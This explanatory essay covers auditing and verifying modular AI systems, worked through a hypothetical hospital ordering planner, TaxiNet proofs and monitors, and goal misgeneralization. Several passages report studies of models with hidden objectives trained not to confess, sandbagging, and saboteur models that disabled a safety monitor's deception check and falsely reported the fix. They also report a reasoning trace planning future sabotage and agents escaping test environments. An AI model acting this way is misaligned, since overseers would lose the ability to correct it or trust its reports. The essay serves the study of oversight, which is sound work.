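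Two other developers use the term "compound AI" for similar combinations. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, along with some end-to-end learning. GM's *Compound AI* argues that end-to-end systems are hard to validate because their internal processes are hard to interpret, and that developers should add constraints, rules and basic physics. These companies are defending their own products. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo.

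An investigator could learn less from Waymo's readable descriptions than the NTSB learned from Uber's classifications. In Tempe, Uber's system applied written rules to the classification to predict a path, so anyone who knew the rules could see how the wrong prediction came about. Waymo's planning module receives embeddings as well as the descriptions. If its vehicle swerved, the list of objects might be correct and the reason for swerving might be in the embeddings.

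### Modules that people have tuned to one another

A fault can be hard to locate even when every module consists of readable code. A climate model, for example, has modules for the atmosphere, the oceans, sea ice and so on. Scientists adjust these modules until the whole model reproduces the observed climate, and an adjustment to one module can compensate for an error in another. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue in *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010) that, as a result, scientists can't generally trace a model's successes or failures to particular modules.

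Suppose the cloud module in a climate model lets in too much sunlight, and scientists have compensated by making the ocean module absorb too much heat. The errors cancel out, so the model gives the right temperatures. If another team then corrects the cloud module, the temperatures will be wrong, and the improved module will look like the faulty one.

End-to-end training adjusts modules to one another in the same way, but automatically and with many more adjustable numbers, as with the forecaster that output 12 boxes a day instead of 6. Uber's rule about discarding past positions was easier to correct because it was a mistake whatever the other modules did, and programmers could change it separately.

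The hospital avoids most of this problem if it buys finished models and connects them with ordinary code, but its staff could reintroduce it manually. Suppose the planner tends to order too much, and the staff rewrite the checker's instructions until it cuts orders by the right amount. If they later replace the planner with a more accurate one, the checker will cut orders that were already right. To avoid this, they should test each component on its own job as well as check the final orders.

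### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Logs help people after something has gone wrong. Engineers also want to prove in advance that a system is safe, even if it contains a network that nobody understands. One method is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they first prove that the rest of the system is safe whenever the network meets some assumption *A*. If they can then prove that the network meets *A*, the whole system is safe.

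In symbols, let *M*<sub>2</sub> be the component that nobody understands, *M*<sub>1</sub> the rest of the system, and *P* the safety property. The expression ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ means that any system that contains *M* and meets *A* also has the property *P*. The rule is

if ⟨*A*, *M*<sub>1</sub>, *P*⟩ and ⟨true, *M*<sub>2</sub>, *A*⟩, then ⟨true, *M*<sub>1</sub> ∥ *M*<sub>2</sub>, *P*⟩

where "true" means that no assumption is necessary and ∥ means that the two parts run together.

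Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied this rule to an experimental Boeing system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line using a camera image. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

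Here *M*<sub>1</sub> is the controller and the movement of the aircraft, and *M*<sub>2</sub> is the camera and TaxiNet. The researchers first checked that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is right. They then allowed the estimates to be wrong in any way, and used a program to work out which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. This set of sequences is called the weakest assumption because it rules out only those that could lead to an accident.

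In the simplest version, the aircraft can be left of centre, in the centre or right of centre, and can be heading left, straight or right. That makes nine possible estimates.

| Controller's command | Estimates that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Go straight | In the centre, heading straight; left of centre, heading right; right of centre, heading left |
| Turn right | Left of centre, heading straight or left; in the centre, heading left |
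| Turn left | Right of centre, heading straight or right; in the centre, heading right |

Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight. If TaxiNet estimates that it is left of centre and heading right, the controller still steers it straight, so the mistake does no harm. If TaxiNet estimates that it is left of centre and heading straight, the controller turns it right, and it ends up right of centre, heading right. The aircraft will then leave the taxiway if it goes straight, and exceed the angle limit if it turns right again. The next estimate therefore has to be one of the three that make the controller turn left.

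The assumption contains one such rule for each position the aircraft can safely reach. There are seven such positions, so the assumption has seven states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. In the most detailed version, with 303 possible estimates, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709. The calculation took about 82 seconds on a laptop. It doesn't use the network, so a network with a thousand times as many weights would not have made it harder.

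The method also produces a specification that nobody had to write in advance. For each position of the aircraft, the specification lists the acceptable estimates, including some that are wrong but harmless. Engineers can test or train a network against this list. Nobody can derive such a list for the hospital's planner, whose job has no precise specification.

### From proof to monitoring

Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove the second half, that TaxiNet meets the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can describe mathematically everything that a camera might see on a taxiway. They proposed instead to monitor the assumption during operation, using a small program that follows TaxiNet's estimates and aborts the operation as soon as their sequence violates the assumption. With the monitor in place, their model of the aircraft never broke either safety limit.

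However, the longer the aircraft taxis, the closer the probability of an abort gets to 1. A more accurate version of TaxiNet only slowed this down. Roughly, if each step has a probability *q* of triggering the monitor, the probability that it has been triggered after *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Even if *q* is only 1%, an abort is 63% likely within 100 steps and 99% likely within 500. The monitor guarantees that the aircraft will either taxi safely or abort, so engineers still have to make sure that aborting is safe. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to.

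The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft. The monitor receives only TaxiNet's estimates. That is enough in the model because the aircraft starts from a known position and each command has a fixed effect, so its position can be calculated from the commands. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface could push the aircraft somewhere else, and the monitor would then apply the rules for the wrong position even if it worked as designed.

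If a guarantee for every case is impossible, engineers can estimate how often the system will fail. In a companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often the network makes each mistake, based on 11,108 labelled images. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of these images. TaxiNet got the heading right in 4,748 of them (67.5%), but mistook it for left in 2,139 and for right in 148. With these frequencies in the model, they could calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change.

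Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much depends on that assumption. They divided the images into bright and dark, and TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright ones but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it started in the centre and heading straight.

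| Lighting | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

Someone with only the pooled figure would overestimate the system's danger in bright light by a factor of ten, and would put its danger in the dark at not much more than half its true level. Nobody would have noticed these errors from the proof, which was valid for the mixture of images it assumed.

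Watson and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simulated racing car that uses lidar. The error probability was 6.9% on a track with four right turns and 33.8% on one with four left turns. They also found a way to limit the error probability when nobody knows in advance which conditions will occur or in what order. But an expert still has to list the possible conditions and provide data for each, so the result doesn't cover fog if nobody thinks of it. Language models can depend on conditions that are much harder to think of, as with the model trained to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

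One improvement to TaxiNet did require opening it. In the companion study, Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in the network's last hidden layers that tended to occur with large errors, and rejected any image that produced such a pattern. About 82% of the images passed. On those, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. Modular design lets us learn a good deal about a system without examining its networks, but a partial look inside can still make the system safer.

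### Spending limits in the hospital

The proof about the taxiing aircraft needs an assumption about its network's estimates because the aircraft depends on good ones. Other limits can be proved without any assumption about the model. Suppose the hospital's ordering code rejects any order above $2,000 and stops ordering when the day's total would exceed $5,000. If this code is the only way to send an order, the assistant can't spend more than $5,000 a day.

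In the notation above, the limit has the form ⟨true, *M*, *P*⟩, where *M* is the ordering code and *P* is the spending limit. The same limit applies whether the planner is working perfectly, favours suppliers with large catalogues, or is carrying out a secret plan to enrich one of them, so the hospital doesn't have to infer the planner's goal from its behaviour before relying on the limit. The limit also restricts only a single number, and a programmer can check it by reading a few lines of code.

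*Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) proposes rules of this kind at every boundary between components. Each message would have declared fields and permitted values. Ordinary software would check it against a numbered version of the rules and record the result. If the hospital lowered its spending limit, staff would change one rule and test that boundary, without retraining a model or searching the instructions of several components for the old limit. The proposal is a design and not a tested product. It would only let people check what crosses a boundary, and the reasoning on either side may still be wrong.

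A spending limit doesn't prevent every kind of harm. An order for the wrong drug might cost only $40, and a limit of $5,000 a day still allows more than $1.8 million of spending a year. The planner could also do harm by ordering nothing, which satisfies any spending limit. To keep the wards supplied, the hospital needs a second rule for when the planner fails to order. For example, ordinary code could repeat the last order that a person approved whenever stock falls below three days' supply.

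A limit can cause harm even when it works exactly as written, as Uber's braking limit did. The vehicle could have slowed at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, but Uber limited automatic braking to 0.71 *g* and added the one-second wait. These rules protected people from false alarms, but in Tempe they prevented the vehicle from braking hard for a real pedestrian. Similarly, a limit of $5,000 a day could stop the hospital from buying supplies after a major accident. A person could have the authority to raise the limit, but the planner would probably supply the explanation that person reads, so it could influence spending above the limit.

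### Wrong labels and wrong connections

The ordering code can enforce a spending limit only if it has the correct prices. Suppose the planner fills in the price and enters $10 a box for 72 boxes when the supplier will charge $100 a box. The code will calculate a total of $720 and approve an order that costs $7,200. The hospital could have the code take prices from the supplier's contract instead. Better still, it could ask its bank to refuse payments above the limit, because the bank checks the amount actually being paid.

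Prices are relatively easy to check against another source, but many of the signals that safety rules depend on come from trained components, where reasoning shortcuts can give a label the wrong meaning. Waymo uses readable descriptions of the road to validate planned routes. If a description omits a pedestrian, a check that relies on it may approve a route through where the pedestrian is standing. Evidence that the check works therefore includes tests of the component that writes the description.

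A limit can also fail because the system's connections are not what people think they are. Uber's vehicle had a factory-fitted Volvo system that could brake for pedestrians, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the automated driving system was in control. It did so because the two systems' radars could have interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The NTSB reports that Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on, and the vehicle avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but independent tests with a crash dummy also found that the Volvo system prevented the collision or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

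A configuration mistake can give a system a connection it should not have. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that such a mistake had connected to the internet.

The hospital's spending limit would fail in the same way if the planner could reach a supplier by email, or if someone had saved the ordering password in a file that the planner can open. Staff can look for such routes without knowing anything about the model. They can submit a $6,000 order to confirm that the code rejects it, and log in with the planner's permissions to try to reach a supplier directly. They need to repeat these tests whenever somebody adds a tool or changes a permission, because the limit depends on the current connections.

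## What boundary records can establish about goals

The hospital's spending limit works whatever the planner's goal is. But the planner can still make many poor choices within that limit, so the hospital would want to know more about its goal before giving it more freedom. Suppose the auditor has a complete, unaltered boundary record for a whole year, with every input, message, tool call and order, including the planner's chain of thought. The auditor might use it to support any of four claims.

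| Claim about the planner | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|
| Its written goal was to buy at the lowest total cost | Yes |
| Its orders matched that goal in the logged cases | Yes, if someone can measure the result |
| It had the means to pursue a different goal | Partly |
| It would pursue the written goal in other cases | Not by itself |

The written goal is part of the planner's input, so it appears in the record word for word. The auditor can also add up the cost of each offer and check whether the planner chose the lowest. A vaguer goal, such as keeping the wards well supplied, would be harder to check, because staff might disagree about whether an order served it.

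The record shows which tools the planner used, and the list of permissions shows which others it could have used. Neither shows everything the model itself can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors could not reliably tell which models were hiding abilities.

The record gives some support for predictions about similar orders. If all 1,000 logged orders match the written goal, the auditor can be 95% confident that the planner violates it in fewer than about 0.3% of such orders. A planner with a violation rate of 0.3% would get through 1,000 orders without a violation only 5% of the time (0.997<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.05). But this figure doesn't cover kinds of offers the planner has never received.

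### Two planners with the same record

Two planners with different goals could produce identical boundary records. One might optimize for the lowest total cost and the other for the lowest price per box. If every supplier includes delivery in its prices for a year, the offer with the lowest price per box always has the lowest total cost as well. Both planners would then place the same 1,000 orders that year and give the same reason each time, that the chosen offer was cheapest.

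Then a new supplier quotes a separate delivery charge, which no supplier has done before. The ward again needs 72 boxes of gloves.

| Supplier | Price per box | Delivery | Total for 72 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier B | $10 | Included | $720 |
| New supplier | $8 | $200 | $776 |

The total-cost planner buys from Supplier B, while the unit-price planner buys from the new supplier, which costs the hospital an extra $56. Nobody could have worked out from the record which planner the hospital had.

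Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. If ten kinds of offer are missing from the record, and each would give the planner three options, the record is compatible with 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 combinations of choices. Most would be too haphazard to count as goals, but the auditor would be left uncertain if even two were sensible.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Let *G*<sub>1</sub> be the goal of low total cost, *G*<sub>2</sub> the goal of a low price per box, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> the planner's choice in case *i*. By Bayes' rule,

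odds afterwards = odds beforehand × Π<sub>*i*</sub> P(*c*<sub>*i*</sub> | *G*<sub>1</sub>) / P(*c*<sub>*i*</sub> | *G*<sub>2</sub>)

where the odds compare *G*<sub>1</sub> with *G*<sub>2</sub>. Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of total cost, and each planner would follow its own rule 95% of the time. In every logged purchase the two goals lead to the same choice, so each fraction is 1, and after 1,000 purchases the odds are still 4 to 1. If the planner then chooses Supplier B over the new supplier, the fraction for that one choice is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the odds rise to 76 to 1.

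### Goals and mistakes in planning

If the planner buys from the new supplier instead, the auditor cannot tell from the purchase whether the planner was aiming for a low price per box, or was aiming for a low total cost but overlooked the delivery charge.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning study such questions by looking for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the behaviour is optimal and describes all the reward functions that fit it. A reward of zero for every action always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

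Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments also removes some of the ambiguity, just as one offer with a delivery charge would distinguish two planners that never make mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. They had people in mind, but their argument applies to any agent that may make systematic mistakes. They explain behaviour by two things: a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planning method *p*, which turns *R* into a policy π, the action that the agent takes in each situation:

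*p*(*R*) = π

An observer who already knows an agent's policy π completely can't learn more about it from further observation. Even then, every reward function *R* fits π, because some planning method produces π from *R*. One such method ignores *R* and always outputs π.

For a planner that always buys the cheapest offer, the possible explanations include these:

| Supposed goal | Supposed planning method |
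|---|---|
| Low cost | Choose the best option according to the goal |
| High cost | Choose the worst option according to the goal |
| None | Follow a fixed rule, whatever the goal |
| To take exactly the actions that it does take | Choose the action with the highest immediate reward |

Most people would accept the first explanation and reject the others as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a preference for simplicity could justify this. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by *K*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the goal and the planning method takes only two minus signs, so

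*K*(−*p*, −*R*) ≈ *K*(*p*, *R*)

and simplicity does not distinguish seeking low costs well from seeking high costs badly. The fixed rule does at least as well. Anyone who has a description of *p* and *R* can produce π by applying one to the other, so no explanation can be much simpler than π itself. The fixed-rule explanation adds almost nothing to π, which makes it about as simple as any explanation can be.

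The paper argues that a realistic explanation of a person's behaviour has to be longer than one that treats the person as following a fixed rule, because it must also describe the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include the size of every such effect, so simplicity would favour the fixed rule over the explanation that people find reasonable. The paper argues for this last step informally and labels it a conjecture. The length of an explanation written as a program also depends on the programming language.

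All the explanations in the table predict the same purchases in every situation, so the hospital can predict what its present planner will do without choosing between them. The choice matters when something changes the planner's abilities. Suppose the hospital gives it a tool that adds delivery charges to prices. A planner that had overlooked the charges should now choose the lowest total, while one that aims for a low price per box should choose as before. But to interpret the result, the hospital has to assume that the tool improves the planning without changing the goal, and the record doesn't establish that.

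### CoinRun

The agents that collected keys for their own sake come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Another experiment in the paper used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any.

In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. A log of those games would fit at least three goals: reaching the coin, moving right, and reaching the wall. When the coin was then put in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

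An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so a log of collected coins doesn't prove that the agent steers towards them. The researchers allowed for this by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents collected the visible coin more often than that, so the coin may still have influenced them a little.

Further tests supported the explanation that the agent was moving right rather than heading for the wall. They also showed that the agent's actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go in a certain direction, while its critic, which predicts future reward and helps to train the actor, had learned to value a certain location. The two parts learned different things despite training together on the same reward, so a correct answer about what one component steers towards may not hold for another.

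Different training methods can also lead to different goals on the same levels. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes an agent that learned to go for the coin. Its algorithm also let it practise on levels with the coin elsewhere, but without any information about rewards there.

### The auditing game

Language models are harder to test than game-playing agents because nobody can list everything they might steer towards. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective, trained it further to conceal that objective, and challenged teams of researchers to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend.

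*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Access seems to have made the difference. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that teams found the objective with access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only send prompts and read the responses failed.

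The losing team could see what crossed the model's interface and could also choose the prompts, which someone with only a boundary record cannot do. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. And because the successful teams had access to the training data, the result doesn't prove that auditors have to look inside a model to find its goal.

AI agents can play the game repeatedly, whereas people can't play again once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor found the objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many auditors in parallel and combined their findings. Success depended on tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and for searching its training data. The researchers had developed the auditor on this game, so it might do worse on others.

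Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test of 56 models, using four combinations of training methods to produce each of 14 hidden behaviours. These included giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The team also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

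| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and the first words of a reply for the model to complete | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods work from outside the model. A second model writes many varied prompts, and the auditor reads the tested model's responses. For example, when one tested model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and found the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

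Tools that read or alter internal activity helped with some models, but slightly reduced the auditor's success with those trained most effectively not to confess. The auditor often got relevant evidence from such a tool but failed to form the right hypothesis. This is evidence that a hidden goal can be uncovered without looking inside the model. However, the successful methods require running the model on unusual inputs, so someone with only a boundary record can't use them. With the hardest group of models, the auditor succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

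The comparison may also depend on how researchers make the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that training a model to have one odd behaviour can damage its general abilities. Across 19 such models, a common tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that scored higher on a general knowledge test (correlation 0.76). Such tools may therefore work better on ordinary models than on damaged test models.

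Auditors can also learn about a model by training it a little further. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made five models that behaved badly only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the responses. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the bad behaviour, and none distinguished these models from five well-behaved ones.

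They then trained each pair of models on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, but let the training change only 5% of the adjustable weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it more broadly and faster than the other. Their measure is

recovered share = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1)

where *e*(*p*) is how strongly a model shows the behaviour after training that could change a fraction *p* of the adjustable weights, and *e*(1) is the same after training that could change all of them. They also tried this on a Qwen model that they had not trained to hide anything. An earlier search had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run computer code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With *p* at 5%, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

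This method requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour, but not to know what triggers it. The hospital could train a copy of its planner on examples of favouring one supplier and compare the result with results from similar models. This requires permission to train the planner, which a boundary record does not provide. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

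How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to do three auditing tasks with different amounts of access, data and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a system treats two groups differently. Detecting lies by large language models required access to only one layer of internal activity, the one nearest the output. Access to internal activity was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported a system's response to a different input. This last result matters here because the hospital's record is only assumed to be perfect, and in practice the company that sells the assistant might also supply the log.

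### Refuting a claim about goals

A record can disprove a claim about the planner's goal without identifying the goal or requiring anyone to inspect the planner. For example, one logged order for $776 when an offer for $720 was available shows that the planner does not always choose the lowest total cost.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how well this works with language models. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated system put the models through many simulated tasks, and a human auditor studied the transcripts. In one task, the model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the monitor stop looking for signs of deception and reported that it had fixed the problem. The auditor correctly identified all five models within two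 hours.

The automated system alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages and the overall summary obscured it. The auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A hospital with a complete record could likewise miss a problem if its staff read only monthly summaries. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit.

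A single bad order may be a mistake, and it disproves only the claim that the planner always follows its written goal. If the planner overpays ten times and the money always goes to the same supplier, a second goal becomes more plausible. Even a confession needs checking, because a model with no hidden behaviour will still invent a goal when its prompt tells it to reveal a secret one, according to the instructions for an AI auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026). Invented goals tend to be generic and vary between answers, so the auditor can ask several times and compare. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a method for training models to report behaviours they learned in earlier training, which may make confessions more useful.

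### Varied tests

The hospital can narrow down the planner's possible goals by creating situations in which those goals lead to different choices. It can take offers from the record, add a delivery charge, and run the planner again without placing any orders.

Variety in training can also change what a system learns to pursue. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agents became much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze game with cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

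These tests need more than a boundary record because someone has to run the planner, and a company may not let investigators do that. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, they were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. They could study what it had done but not test what it would do in other circumstances.

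No set of tests covers everything. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if two hypotheses about a model predict the same behaviour in every test, the tests can't distinguish them, however differently the model would behave elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as an argument against testing. The paper also gives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

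*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action, and *I* is how much information the model's input contains about whether the model is in a test. The formula assumes that tests and real use are equally common. If *I* is 0.005, on a scale where a coin toss contains 0.69, then *V* is at most 0.1. A planner that chooses the cheapest offer in 99% of tests would then do so in at least 89% of real cases.

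The hospital can keep *I* low by making its tests look like ordinary mornings. This protects the hospital against a planner that behaves well only when it detects a test, but much less against new kinds of offer. If real suppliers start to quote delivery charges and the tests never included any, the charges distinguish real use from testing, so *I* rises and the limit weakens.

The hospital should test the whole assistant as well as the planner. In another study from April 2026, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

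### Records in human institutions

Hospitals also supervise human buyers through receipts and accounts, so one might argue that a planner should not have to meet a higher standard.

But people bring a lot of other knowledge to such records. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, although behaviour alone can't establish either. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A manager whose buyer has found the lowest price all year will expect the buyer to notice a delivery charge, because almost anyone would. These assumptions vary even among people. One study found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour.

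The planner learned from human text and often responds as a person would, so these assumptions are a reasonable starting point for it too, but they are less reliable. Hubinger and colleagues' model started inserting vulnerabilities into code because the year had changed, which we would not expect of a human programmer. The same year of good orders is therefore weaker evidence about a planner than about a person.

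However, the hospital can test a planner in ways it couldn't test an employee. It can repeat the same morning a thousand times with different offers, and the planner will retain nothing between runs. It can also train a copy on examples of bad behaviour and then discard it. Human institutions also limit how much an employee can spend, rather than relying on records alone.

### Goals that need long plans

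Some goals may be too complicated to pursue without writing anything down. Suppose the planner had the goal of making the hospital dependent on one supplier. It might have to let other contracts lapse, run down certain stocks at the right time and keep track of these steps for months. Because of the limit on opaque serial depth, much of that plan would have to appear in the record, so finding no trace of it would be real evidence against such a goal.

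Written reasoning can reveal a goal that a model's actions don't. In a simulated task, an employee pressed one of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained to release another AI model without authorisation. It refused, and anyone who saw only the refusal would have approved. But in its written reasoning, the model referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that refusing might earn it more freedom to do so later.

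A harmful plan can also consist of notes that look harmless. "Ask Supplier C for a quarterly quote" and "Reduce glove stock in March" are ordinary instructions, and an auditor might not connect them. Models can also learn to do harm without writing out the reasoning behind it. When Treutlein and colleagues removed the written reasoning about sabotage from the training examples, the models still learned to commit sabotage. Wang and colleagues found that some models that could answer only yes or no were harder to audit than retrained versions that could explain themselves.

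A preference for a low price per box, like one for large catalogues, requires no plan. As long as every supplier includes delivery in its prices, either planner could produce a year of complete and accurate reasoning about which offer is cheapest.
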